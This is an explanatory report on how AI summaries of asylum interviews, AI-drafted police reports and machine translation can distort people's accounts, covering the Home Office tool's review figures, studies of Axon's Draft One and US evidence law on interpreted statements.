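An accurate transcript is little help to a claimant if the official deciding the case relies on a poor summary of it. The best-documented example is the Asylum Case Summarisation tool, which the Home Office introduced for its asylum caseworkers in April 2026. By July, Home Office specialists had checked 203 of its summaries and failed 45, or 22%. The Home Office has published neither those summaries nor a list of their faults, so outsiders have to infer what was wrong with the 45 that failed.

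### From transcript to summary

The tool uses a language model to condense an asylum interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more, into a short document. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the aim is to help caseworkers grasp a case quickly or refresh their memory of it.

The model never receives the original speech, so a date that the interpreter mistranslated goes into the summary as the claimant's own.

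The transcript may also lack important facts, and a summary of it can still read as smoothly as a summary of a thorough interview. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who monitors the Home Office's work, found in *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) that interviewers sometimes asked applicants to limit their answers and did not explore important facts properly. More than 80% of the caseworkers who answered his office's survey thought they had too little time for interviews, which were supposed to last about two hours. The Home Office responded that it had allowed up to three hours since November 2024.

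The tool runs on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, according to Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation. The Home Office has publicly described it only as "a Large Language Model". Earlier accounts are less specific. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (January 2026) refers to "ChatGPT-4" and reports that the Home Office developed the tool with the company Methods Analytics. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* describes a "GPT-4-based model". The Home Office may therefore have changed models between the pilot, which began in May 2024, and the rollout. A newer model might summarise more faithfully, but its test results would not show how well this tool works.

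The Home Office has refused to release the prompt, the written instructions that tell the model what to include. The prompt could greatly affect the summary. For example, a model instructed to list the main events might leave out a claimant's explanation of why he had not mentioned one of them before. Open Rights Group adds that nothing guarantees the prompt stays the same from case to case.

Even the start date was briefly unclear. On 28 April 2026 Norris, then the responsible minister, told Parliament in one answer that the tool had become operational the day before, and in another that it was "not yet fully operational".

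### How a summary can change an account

A one-page summary of a 50-page transcript leaves out about 98% of the text. Open Rights Group argues that summarising an asylum case always requires omission, simplification and selection. This is equally true when a person writes the summary. The danger to the claimant depends on which details the summary omits.

Suppose the Tamil speaker from the first section says in his interview that police held him overnight in "maybe March or April" 2019, and that the army held him for three days that August, when a soldier sexually assaulted him. He explains that he didn't mention the assault at his screening interview because the interpreter came from his home town and he was afraid people there would find out. A summariser could reduce this to "Police and soldiers detained the claimant for three days in March 2019 and sexually assaulted him."

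The sentence omits his reason for not mentioning the assault earlier. A caseworker who compares the summary with the screening form finds a serious allegation that appears only in the later account, without his explanation, which is only in the transcript.

The summary also turns his guess about the month into a fact. If his witness statement gives April, it agrees with the interview but conflicts with the summary. A model can easily drop words such as "maybe" and "I think" because the sentence is shorter without them and still grammatical. An official needs those words to judge whether two dates conflict, because someone who admitted he was unsure has not contradicted himself when he later names the other month.

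Finally, the summary merges two detentions into one. As a result, his statement that the police let him go the next morning seems to contradict a three-day detention, and the police seem to have taken part in an assault that he blamed on a soldier. Each phrase in the summary resembles something in the transcript, so a quick check might not reveal the mistake.

A summariser can also attribute the interviewer's words to the claimant. If the official asks, "Were the soldiers who beat you in uniform?" and the claimant answers that it was dark, a summary might state that uniformed soldiers beat him. If he later says he couldn't see what they wore, he appears to have changed his story.

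Some errors initially help the claimant. If he gave two incompatible dates, the summary might include only one, and a caseworker who relied on it would not ask him about the other. The Home Office's representative could still find the contradiction in the transcript before an appeal and raise it at the hearing, and the claimant would have had no earlier chance to explain it.

Links from each sentence of the summary to a page of the transcript would make wrong dates and invented facts easier to catch, but they would not reveal omissions, because a missing fact has no sentence to link from. Illingworth, who writes a newsletter about AI, observes that readers can notice an omission only if they already know what should be there. The claimant knows what the summary should include but never sees it.

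These examples are invented to illustrate what can go wrong when a language model summarises an interview. Nobody outside the Home Office knows how often this tool makes each kind of error.

### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office tested the tool in two asylum offices, in two eight-week phases. In May and June 2024, 60 caseworkers used it and 15 worked without it. In September and October, 45 used it and 15 did not. Over both phases, the caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

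Caseworkers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies about 49 minutes per transcript instead of 72. These figures are a rough guide, because caseworkers reported their own times and the Home Office chose the two offices for their availability. Some users saved little time because the summaries did not show where in the transcript the information came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple.

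Technical specialists reviewed every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% for being inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. The Home Office did not report how many summaries had false statements and how many had gaps.

Another widely quoted figure is that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. It comes from a survey after the first phase, which 26 of the 60 caseworkers answered, so the 23% is about six people. A second survey got only six replies, which the Home Office excluded. When an MP asked about error rates in April 2026, Norris cited both the 9% and the 23% without mentioning how few people had answered the first survey. Critics have been just as careless, and *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing for Parliament, describes the roughly six people from the first survey as "23% of caseworkers".

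Users' confidence in a summary does not measure its accuracy, because they may miss errors or doubt a good summary. Another result from the same survey is more useful because it hints at omissions. Although 77% of respondents felt that the summary helped them understand a case quickly, only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information. The Home Office did not report whether the others wanted more or less.

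The Home Office concluded that the tool had no effect on the quality of decisions, after reviewers found that a similar proportion of sampled decisions from both groups met the standard. But specialists had already removed the worst summaries, so the comparison could not show how those would affect caseworkers' decisions. The Home Office also didn't report how many decisions the reviewers examined.

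The reviewers recorded their results in Calibre, the Home Office's system for assessing casework. Tuckett later questioned the reliability of such assessments. Senior caseworkers are supposed to check how well technical specialists assess decisions, but some offices were not doing these checks. In the offices that did them, only 38% of the results for decisions were satisfactory in the year to October 2025. These results came after the pilot, but they are a reason for caution about its finding.

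None of the faults that the reviewers found in decisions was reported to be linked to the tool, but a reviewer might not recognise such a link. If a summary merged two detentions and the caseworker repeated the mistake, the caseworker would seem to have misread the transcript.

The Home Office acknowledged that the pilot was small and recommended fixing the tool's limitations before a full rollout and evaluating it again afterwards. A spokesperson has since said the department will publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

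### The checks on live summaries

After the rollout, Home Office specialists continued to check a sample of summaries. Of the 203 they checked between April and July 2026, 139 passed, 45 failed, and the other 19 have no published result.

Illingworth reports that a summary gets a second review if it fails or a specialist flags it. The specialists reviewed 56 summaries a second time and failed 30. If all 45 initial failures were among the 56, the other 11 were flagged summaries. The published figures don't show whether those 11 came from the unexplained 19, which would leave eight unaccounted for, or from summaries that had passed.

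It is also unclear whether the second review overrides the first. If it does, at least 15 of the 45 initial failures did not fail again, and the final failure rate is 15%. If a failure at either stage counts, the rate could be as high as 28%.

| What counts as a failure | Number | Share of 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the second review | 30 | 15% |
| Failed the first review | 45 | 22% |
| Failed either review, at most | 56 | 28% |
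| Failed the first review or has no published result | 64 | 32% |

If the specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, the 95% confidence interval for the first-review failure rate is about 17% to 28%. But Open Rights Group calls the method "dip sampling", and no published information shows that it was random. The true rate could be lower if the specialists favoured long or complicated cases, or higher if they mostly chose straightforward ones.

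Open Rights Group concludes that the 22% and 15% are both significantly higher than the pilot's 9%, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. The tool may well perform worse in everyday use than it did in the pilot, but the figures don't prove this, because the specialists may have applied different standards and the model may have changed.

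The marking form is one reason to doubt the comparison. In the pilot, specialists could remove a summary for missing information alone. The live form has five criteria. According to a freedom of information answer from September 2026, quoted by Illingworth, a summary fails if the specialist judges it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores it 2 or below for factual consistency. Specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a low relevance score cannot fail a summary.

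The one-sentence summary of the Tamil speaker's account would probably fail on consistency because it merges two detentions. A version that described both detentions correctly but left out the sexual assault would contain only true statements and would still give a caseworker the outline of the case. A strict specialist might call it useless as an outline and fail it, while another might give it a low score for relevance but let it pass.

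Some of the 139 summaries that passed may therefore have left out something important, and some of the 45 that failed may have been accurate, since a specialist can also fail a summary for being unhelpful. The Home Office would have to publish the scores for each criterion and the errors behind them before anyone could estimate how many summaries could harm a claimant.

Open Rights Group estimates that the specialists checked only 0.3% of all summaries. The group assumes one summary per asylum case and an average of 17,515 cases a month, or about 70,000 in four months. The Home Office has not disclosed the actual number of summaries. The tool started only on 27 April, so three months would be a better basis and would raise the share to about 0.4%. The share would be higher still if some cases had no interview to summarise.

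On any of these estimates, caseworkers now receive most summaries without specialist review, which every summary had in the pilot. If 15% to 22% of live summaries would fail that review, and failures are independent, a caseworker who uses ten summaries has about an 80% to 92% chance of receiving at least one that would fail.

Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. This low number doesn't show that the summaries are good, because people have to notice an error before they can report it, and busy people often don't bother. Open Rights Group overstates the problem when it lists among its findings that the summaries have no quality assurance, since it also reports the specialists' checks. It would be fairer to say that the checks are few and that nobody independent carries them out.

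### Do caseworkers still read the transcript?

The Home Office's main defence is that a person decides each case, so a faulty summary should not determine the outcome. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. A caseworker who reads the whole transcript can see that the Tamil speaker described two detentions, even if the summary is wrong.

Illingworth replies that the 23 minutes saved would have been spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. That is plausible, but the summary could also help people read the transcript faster, because someone who already knows the outline of a story can follow it more quickly and has less need to go back over it. A caseworker who also conducted the interview may need only a reminder. The pilot recorded how long people spent on transcripts but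 not which pages they read, so it can't show how much of the saving came from skipping pages.

A rule that caseworkers must read everything is weak evidence that they do, because pressure to work quickly gives them a reason to skip material. In a survey for Tuckett's inspection, 84% of caseworkers thought that senior managers put quantity before quality. Managers had raised productivity targets in July 2025, when no main asylum office was meeting its quality targets.

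A caseworker can also read everything without checking the summary against it. According to Alsherif and Deen, caseworkers have no duty to check the tool's output against its source, and a summary can shape their view of the case even though a person signs the decision. A caseworker who has just read in the summary that the detention lasted three days could then read about one night in police custody and assume it was part of the same event.

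The Home Office's routine quality checks are unlikely to catch this. They assess whether a caseworker considered all the documents supporting a claim, but Illingworth reports that they don't cover the summary itself. A caseworker could honestly confirm having read the whole file and still have misunderstood it because of the summary.

It is unclear whether the tool has made the asylum system faster. The Electronic Immigration Network reports a calculation by Open Rights Group that the Home Office has made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month since April 2026 than in the same period of 2025. The average wait between the main interview and the decision has grown by 29%. The tool may not be the cause, because the backlog had already shrunk by late 2025 and offices had been losing caseworkers at a rate of 42% a year. But the figures do show that saving 23 minutes on a transcript need not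 lead to an earlier decision.

### What claimants can see and challenge

Claimants normally don't know the summary exists. In August 2026 Anna Turley, Norris's successor as minister, wrote that asylum seekers "are not specifically told AI has been used" in their cases. The Home Office did not tell claimants during the pilot either.

Norris defended this practice by saying that the Home Office does not release details of its processes or tools to claimants, and that AI has not changed this. The argument has some force, because caseworkers have always been able to make private notes that claimants had no right to correct. Caseworkers could also misremember an interview without using AI.

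A caseworker who writes notes has to read or hear the account first and can later explain what a note meant, but one who uses an AI summary may start from a text that nobody at the Home Office wrote or checked. The same model also summarises interviews for every office, and if it tends to leave out expressions of uncertainty or explanations for late disclosure, no individual claimant would see the pattern.

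In *New report*, an October 2026 press release from Open Rights Group, the Scottish National Party MP Pete Wishart argues that people cannot challenge AI output unless they know that officials used AI. According to a legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned, using the tools is probably unlawful. The Home Office has not listed them in the government's public register of algorithms.

The transcript still gives claimants some protection. If a refusal letter states that the Tamil speaker described a single detention, his lawyer can point to the pages where he described two. An omission is harder to expose. If a refusal letter omits the man's reason for not mentioning the assault earlier, his lawyer can show that he gave one, but can't tell whether the caseworker rejected it, overlooked it or never read it. The lawyer would need the summary to check whether the tool had left it out.

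No published case seems to link a refusal to a faulty summary, and Open Rights Group names none after a six-month investigation. This is only weak evidence that the summaries have done no harm, because the tool has been in general use for about seven months and claimants who don't know about it have no reason to ask for the summary.

An official inspection could compare the summaries with the transcripts and refusal letters. Bot Mutiny, citing WIRED, reports that the borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's topics, but won't confirm which topics are being considered. The inspectorate had already found the "effectiveness and reliability" of one Home Office AI tool to be "varied". That tool appears to be a separate program that searches country policy, because the inspectors finished gathering evidence in December 2025, four months before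 caseworkers across the country received the summariser.

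## What happens when AI drafts the police report?

A claimant's lawyer can check the Home Office's summaries against a transcript. In American policing, a language model can draft the record itself, which an officer then edits and signs. The best-known product is Draft One, from the body-camera maker Axon. One Florida sheriff's office produced more than 3,000 reports with it between December 2024 and March 2025, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) describes a small but growing number of Michigan departments that use AI this way.

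### From the camera to the signature

When an officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio, and speech recognition software transcribes it. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the officer can request a draft five minutes later. He chooses one or more recordings and enters the type of incident, the severity of any charge and whether the police made an arrest. He also picks a length, from about 200 to 800 words. The software then suggests details to add, and he can type or dictate notes.

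A language model combines the transcript and the notes into a narrative. It does not use the video, so it has no information about a gesture or an injury that nobody mentioned aloud. By default it writes in the first person, as if the officer had written the report. An undated Axon product page lists the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, but Axon may have changed the model since.

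The model has instructions to leave a marked blank when it lacks a detail, such as a suspect's height. The officer must fill in or delete every blank before submitting the report. He can check the draft against the transcript and the recording, which appear beside it. He then types his name under a statement that he has reviewed the report and believes it matches his recollection, and submits it to a supervisor or pastes it into his department's records system.

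### How a speaker's words can change

Suppose an officer answers a call about a domestic dispute. A woman tells him that her boyfriend pushed her, and the boyfriend says, "I didn't push her." If the software transcribes "didn't" as "did", the transcript contains a false confession. The same happens if the woman's brother says, "I pushed her out of the way," and the software attributes his words to the boyfriend. A threat from a television character could also end up in the report as the boyfriend's.

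The narrative can be wrong even when the transcript is perfect. While the officer repeats the woman's allegation, the boyfriend might say "yeah" to show that he is listening. EFF asks whether Draft One would treat such a "yeah" as agreement or even a confession. It cites no case of this happening, but a model that condenses a long conversation has to interpret each "yeah". If this one becomes "acknowledged pushing her" in the draft, a reader can't see that he said only one word, and his later denial looks like a change of story.

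Noise makes such errors more likely. The ACLU (2024), an American civil liberties group, cites customers' reports that Draft One performs worse on long interviews, pursuits, traffic accidents and recordings interrupted by radio chatter. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), which proposes a rival system, also warns that language models can fail to filter out such interference.

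Axon advises officers in noisy places to repeat what people tell them, because the camera picks up the officer's voice best. Repeating a statement gives the speaker a chance to object, but it can also replace his words with the officer's. If a man mumbles that he pushed past his girlfriend and the officer repeats it as "You pushed her," the officer's version is the clearest sentence in the recording.

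According to the user guide, dated May 2026, Draft One works only in English, and officers who can translate should do so aloud. An officer who does this acts as interpreter, investigator and author of the report. But an earlier product card, Axon's *Draft One*, advertises English reports from mixed English and Spanish audio with no manual translation. If that feature works as described, an officer who knows no Spanish could sign a report of a Spanish speaker's account with no more ability to check it than the Kansas trooper had to check Google Translate.

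### The officer who became a frog

In December 2025, police in Heber City, Utah, were testing AI report writing when a draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog. In FOX 13's *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, a sergeant explained that *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. "That's when we learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports," he said.

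The department was trying out both Axon's Draft One and a rival, Code Four, so the story is not clear evidence against Draft One. A press account in the AI Incident Database quotes another officer, Sever, who remembered a similar report but blamed a Harry Potter film. In his version, a magic book also began granting wishes. He may have been describing the same incident or a second one.

Sever said that until he reached that passage, the report had looked as if an officer wrote it. He could reject the claim that an officer had turned into a frog without replaying the recording, because it was impossible. But suppose a character in the film had said, "I only had a couple of drinks," and the report attributed this to a driver at the scene. Because drivers often say such things, the officer would catch the error only by remembering that this driver hadn't said it or by replaying the recording.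 A supervisor who wasn't there would have even less reason to question it.

Departments can set Draft One to insert absurd errors, such as a spy network of "highly trained squirrels", which the officer must remove before he can submit the report. This gives him a reason to read the draft. But he can delete these errors without comparing any of the draft with the recording, so removing them is not evidence that the driver made the admission.

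### Does the software save time?

Axon's product page suggests that Draft One could halve the time officers spend on reports, and a company press release quoted an officer who put the saving at 82%. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim in Manchester, New Hampshire. The researchers randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, then measured the time between opening and submitting each of 755 reports.

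There was no significant difference in the time officers took per report. In the main analysis, the Draft One group was about 30 minutes faster per report, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 107 minutes faster to 48 minutes slower because a few reports took extremely long. That result alone does not rule out a large saving. The analysis of the 732 reports finished within four hours is more informative. In it, the Draft One group was about two minutes slower, with an interval from six minutes faster to ten minutes slower. The other officers averaged about 51 minutes, so even the favourable end of the interval is a saving of only 12%.

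Adams and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Many officers already used templates for common incidents, and much of the work is entering data about people and property, which Draft One did not do for them. Ian Adams, the criminologist who led the study, told the broadcaster KQED that it was a study of "one agency, about one outcome at one point in time". The software has also changed since 2024.

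Other evidence is mixed. The Heber City sergeant said AI saved him six to eight hours a week. But police in Anchorage, Alaska, found that reviewing the drafts cut into the time saved, according to EFF. In Lafayette, Indiana, officers tested Form One, a simpler Axon product that fills in report fields. Forbes found that Form One got names and number plates wrong even when people had stated them clearly, according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026). One officer complained that a 30-second form now took three minutes. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished product.

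For a suspect or witness, the time an officer spends reviewing the draft matters more than the total time spent on the report. An officer who carefully compares the draft with a half-hour recording may save little or no time. If the officer saves a lot of time, the draft could have needed few corrections, or the officer could have barely checked it.

### Are the reports any better?

In a later experiment, Adams and other researchers asked 92 police officers ranked sergeant or above to assess reports from a randomised trial. The reviewers had been responsible for approving reports for an average of nearly 22 years. They made 354 assessments of 80 reports, 20 of which officers had drafted with Draft One, according to the ACLU. The reviewers did not know which reports these were, and they did no better than chance when they tried to identify them.

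The reviewers found no overall difference in quality, but they rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy. Adams told the ACLU that the difference in accuracy would move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak. The p-value was 0.038, which would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing six aspects of quality. All six ratings were lower for the AI-assisted reports, but they are not independent results, because a reviewer who dislikes one aspect of a report will often mark down the others too. The ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed, which may differ from how well it matched the recording.

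The reviewers approved only about 22% of the reports in each group. They expressed doubts about the AI-assisted reports but did not reject more of them. They also rated those reports as less complete, as one would expect when the software works only from audio. The ACLU takes the lower ratings as a sign that AI prose does not fool experienced managers. The matching approval rates are less encouraging, because a report needs approval to enter the file.

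Axon's own study reached a more favourable conclusion. Its 24 experts rated Draft One reports as equal to officers' own for completeness, neutrality and objectivity, and better for terminology and coherence. But according to Axon's description of the method, the experts did not rate accuracy, so a report that falsely states that a man acknowledged a push could score well on all five measures.

Axon (2024) also reports no statistically significant racial difference in mistakes, omissions or incriminating words. This can mean that no difference exists or that the study was too small to detect one. Trained court reporters made serious errors with African American English, so the question is worth testing independently on recorded speech.

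### Axon's safeguards and its critics

Axon's main answer to its critics is that an officer must review and approve every report. It also says it has turned off the model's "creativity" to prevent embellishment. This presumably means the model chooses words less randomly, which should make drafts more consistent and may prevent some fabrications. But if the transcript wrongly contains "I did push her", the model is still most likely to report a confession.

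The marked blanks are also meant to prevent fabrication, because the model can insert one instead of a guess. They work only when the model detects that something is missing, and a transcript with the wrong word or the wrong speaker has no visible gap.

Some other safeguards depend on a department's settings. Draft One is off by default for felonies and for incidents that end in an arrest, but a department can allow both. If the software blocks an officer, the officer can change the incident type and try again, although the log records this. Departments can require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words. Moving words around and filling in blanks count as changes, so an officer can meet the requirement without correcting anything a witness supposedly said.

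In the version for departments that use another company's records system, an officer can copy up to half the draft, 250 characters at a time, before he has to sign. When an administrator creates a new type of user account, its holders can generate drafts from transcripts by default but can't play the recordings until someone grants permission, so they could edit a draft without being able to check it against the original speech.

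Axon compares Draft One to the phone lines many officers already use to dictate reports, which they then sign. The officer vouches for the text either way, so the comparison works for responsibility. It works less well for authorship, because Draft One generates the wording that describes a suspect's answer, while a typist takes down the officer's wording.

Police and prosecutors disagree about whether an officer's review is enough. The City of Boulder, Colorado, acknowledges that Draft One's narratives can contain mistakes and relies on officers to correct them. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police they would not accept narratives produced with AI, though they hoped the products would become reliable.

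### Can anyone tell who wrote what?

In July 2025 EFF reported that Draft One did not save its first draft or any later version. Once an officer had pasted the text into a report and closed the window, only the officer could say, from memory, which sentences the software had written. An Axon product manager had said publicly that this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors.

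The Florida sheriff's office could count its AI-assisted reports because each one carried a disclosure that staff could search for. Lafayette's police, who did not require a disclosure, told EFF that they could not produce a list of theirs. In Aurora, Colorado, officers typically paste the draft into a Word document, edit it and transfer it to the records system, according to Westword.

Axon argued that officers who use a word processor don't have to keep every draft. EFF replied that a word processor records one person's thinking, while Draft One combines a company's text with an officer's, so the two versions should count as separate records. EFF has the better argument when a speaker disputes a sentence in the report, such as an admission. If the first draft contains the sentence, the speaker's lawyer can look for a transcription or drafting error. If it doesn't, the officer added the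 sentence afterwards, and the lawyer can ask why.

This has partly changed. California now requires police departments to keep the original draft, and Axon's current guide describes an option to do so, planned for December 2025. The option is off by default and available only in the United States. Axon does not save the edited versions, but a lawyer with the original could compare it with the final report. Departments can also now list Draft One's use across all their officers, which EFF could not find a way to do in 2025.

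Even when a department keeps the original draft, the software doesn't store the officer's typed or dictated notes that went into it. If that draft contains an admission that isn't in the recording, the log can show that the officer added notes, but not whether the admission came from those notes or from the model. The officer might not remember whether the notes included it.

### Who relies on the report?

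Police reports are often the only official account of an incident, the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson writes in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025). They influence whether a judge finds probable cause, whether a defendant stays in custody before trial, and what plea deal a prosecutor offers, all of which can happen before anyone cross-examines the officer.

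In the boyfriend's case, a prosecutor who reads that he "acknowledged pushing her" may charge him with assault. A judge deciding on bail may treat the admission as strong evidence, and his lawyer may advise him to take a plea offer because of it. Adams and colleagues write that Ferguson is especially concerned about minor offences, because the report can disproportionately influence pleas and sentences. If the man pleads guilty, the case may end without anyone listening for what he said after "yeah".

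Ferguson also argues that writing the report is a safeguard. An officer who has to explain his suspicion in his own words takes responsibility for it, but Draft One writes the first version for him. A review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that many police reports are already largely boilerplate with new names and dates, which Ferguson acknowledges. The software may therefore replace less careful thought than his argument implies.

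Another advantage of the software is that it drafts from a recording, which people can usually check later, whereas an officer who writes from memory may leave no recording. Draft One could also preserve an exact phrase that the officer would have forgotten. These advantages help a defendant only if somebody plays the recording before the important decisions in the case.

An error in the report can also affect the officer's later testimony. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* explains that officers who testify months or years after an incident typically rely on their reports for the details. Reading a draft might also alter what they remember, and Spearing has investigated this possibility experimentally. The boyfriend could then face an officer who sincerely repeats the software's mistake under oath. According to Fortune (2024), Axon's chief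 executive said prosecutors were worried about the opposite problem, that an officer would disown the report in court because AI wrote it.

### When the doubt fell on the officer

In November 2025, a federal judge in Chicago criticised an immigration agent for using ChatGPT to write a use-of-force report. Journalists and protesters had sued over the force that agents used against them, and the government submitted written reports and body-camera footage in its defence. One video showed the agent asking ChatGPT to write the report from a short sentence and several images. In a footnote quoted by Gizmodo, Judge Sara Ellis wrote that this "further undermines their credibility and may explain the inaccuracy of these reports".

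The agent gave ChatGPT far less information than Draft One takes from a full recording, so the model had to invent most of any detailed narrative. Ellis did not find that ChatGPT had caused any particular error. Her *Opinion and Order* (2025) set out other reasons she already had to distrust the reports. Agents had written, for example, that a cyclist threw a bicycle at them, but the video showed agents taking a protester's bicycle and throwing it aside. She wrote that such inconsistencies mattered even if they seemed minor, because "every minor inconsistency adds up".

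Asylum judges reason in much the same way about applicants, but Ellis had hours of video to compare with the reports. She saw that the reports didn't match the events, and she held the agents responsible for what they had submitted.

The opinion no longer has legal force. The protesters dropped the case after the immigration operation in Chicago wound down, and in March 2026 an appeals court vacated both the injunction and Ellis's factual findings. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* attributes the court's decision to the breadth of the injunction and to the fact that the government could not get the findings reviewed once the case had ended.

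## How does the law turn the intermediary's words into the speaker's words?

The immigration agents in Chicago had themselves submitted the reports that Judge Ellis held against them. But a court or tribunal can also hold people to English words they neither chose nor understood.

Suppose a Dari speaker tells an American border officer, through a translation app, that he didn't see his brother after soldiers took the brother away. The app misses the negation, and the officer notes, "Applicant saw his brother after the arrest." At his asylum hearing, the man says he never saw his brother again. The error is hard to correct for four reasons. The law may treat the app's English as his own statement, and it may treat his signature or silence as confirmation. He has to prove that the English is wrong and that the error affected the outcome. If he loses, an appeal tribunal will usually defer to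 the judge who disbelieved him.

### The language conduit rule

American courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. The rule doesn't cover a defendant's own statements when the prosecution uses them against him, so an officer can testify that the defendant said, "I knew the passport was fake." But if the defendant said this in Creole and the officer speaks only English, the officer can repeat only what the interpreter said. The language conduit rule lets the officer testify anyway, by treating the interpreter's words as the defendant's own.

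The leading case is *United States v. Nazemian* (1991). As the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Garcia* recounts, an undercover drug agent testified about what Nazemian had said in a language he didn't understand. A friend of the agent's informant had translated for him but never testified. The case raised issues under both the hearsay rule and the Confrontation Clause, which gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. According to a 2023 opinion from the District Court of the Virgin Islands, the *Nazemian* court reasoned that if the translated words were Nazemian's own, she "cannot claim that she was denied the opportunity to confront herself".

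The Ninth Circuit (2024) still uses four factors from that case to decide whether an interpreter was merely a conduit:

- which party supplied the interpreter
- whether the interpreter had a motive to mislead or distort
- the interpreter's qualifications and language skill
- whether later actions were consistent with the translated words

The last factor works well for a drug deal. If the speaker promises a delivery on Tuesday in the translation and the drugs arrive that day, the translation was probably right. But an asylum seeker describes events that are already over, so nothing the Dari speaker does afterwards can show whether he said "saw" or "didn't see".

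In *United States v. Charles* (2013), the Eleventh Circuit rejected the idea that an interpreter's words are the speaker's own under the Confrontation Clause. Manoucheka Charles, a Creole speaker from Haiti, had arrived at Miami airport with a fraudulent travel document, and a border officer questioned her through a telephone interpreter. The only dispute at trial was whether she had known the document was fraudulent, and the only evidence that she knew was the officer's memory of what the interpreter told him. According to the officer, Charles said she had read the document on the plane and "noticed that the document was illegal because it didn't fit her profile".

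The prosecution didn't call the interpreter, so the defence could not ask which Creole word had been translated as "illegal" or what else it might mean. Ross, in the University of Chicago Law Review, gives a similar example of a driver who supposedly confessed through an interpreter to knowing that his car was "loaded". He may have meant loaded with drugs or just with petrol.

The officer had testified as if Charles had spoken to him in English. The judges held that there were two sets of statements, Charles's in Creole and the interpreter's in English. Interpreters convey concepts and cannot just exchange one word for another, so Charles had a right to cross-examine the interpreter about the English statements.

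The appeal court still affirmed her conviction. Her lawyer had not raised the point at trial, and an appeal court corrects such an error only if it was "plain". The error was not plain because there was no binding precedent in that circuit, according to *Charles* (2013), a post on the blog Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals - Published Opinions.

The decision also doesn't require the original translator to testify in every case. In a later case about recorded telephone calls, the Eleventh Circuit allowed English transcripts without the translator's testimony. An agent who had listened to the calls and a man who had taken part in them both testified that the translations were substantially accurate, and the defence could cross-examine them. Prosecutors could introduce a machine translation in the same way if a recording exists and someone who knows both languages has compared it with the English.

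State courts disagree too. The Oregon Supreme Court rejected the conduit rule in 2008, according to the Library of Defense, a guide for defence lawyers. A bilingual school tutor had interpreted for someone who reported sexual abuse to the police. The court treated the translated report as double hearsay, so the prosecution needed a separate legal basis for admitting the tutor's words. A Nebraska decision, *State v. Martinez*, admits a translation of a defendant's statements if the translator is qualified, testifies and faces cross-examination, according to Justia's summary.

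### Could translation software be a conduit?

The *Nazemian* factors suit software poorly. Software has no motive to mislead, so a court could count that factor in the government's favour however poor the translation is. Courts ask about motive because a hostile interpreter may distort what a speaker says, but software can distort it without a motive, for example by dropping a negation. If the officer supplied the app, that should count in the speaker's favour, as it would with a human interpreter.

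Language skill ought to matter most, but the software's skill varies by language and version. The court would therefore need test results for the version the officer used, on speech in the speaker's language recorded in similar conditions.

Slator's *Google Translate for Police Translation Communication* reports on a Pennsylvania case about a driver's consent to a search. The district judge accepted that an officer had communicated "reasonably well" through Google Translate, but would not presume that it was accurate without further verification, because it "need only fail once to obviate a suspect's consent". The judge still ruled against the driver. The judge's concern about a single failure applies equally to testimony, since one lost negation can reverse what a witness said.

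Under *Charles*, the defence can cross-examine whoever made the English statement. Nobody can cross-examine an app, and an officer who read its output from a phone doesn't know why the app produced "saw". A court might therefore exclude the translation. Or it might decide that only people can be witnesses, so the Confrontation Clause doesn't cover software. The defendant would then have less protection against an app than against a human interpreter.

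The hearsay rule may leave the same gap. Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts amendments to the evidence rules, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the rule is "likely to be inapplicable" to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination.

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes closing this gap by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. In an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he points out that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. For translations, courts would still have to decide whether the English statement was the app's or the speaker's, the question that divided the courts in *Nazemian* and *Charles*.

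### The stalled Rule 707

Furman's committee has drafted a different solution, based on the software's reliability. Its proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the existing standards for expert testimony to AI output offered without an expert witness. The output would have to rest on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case.

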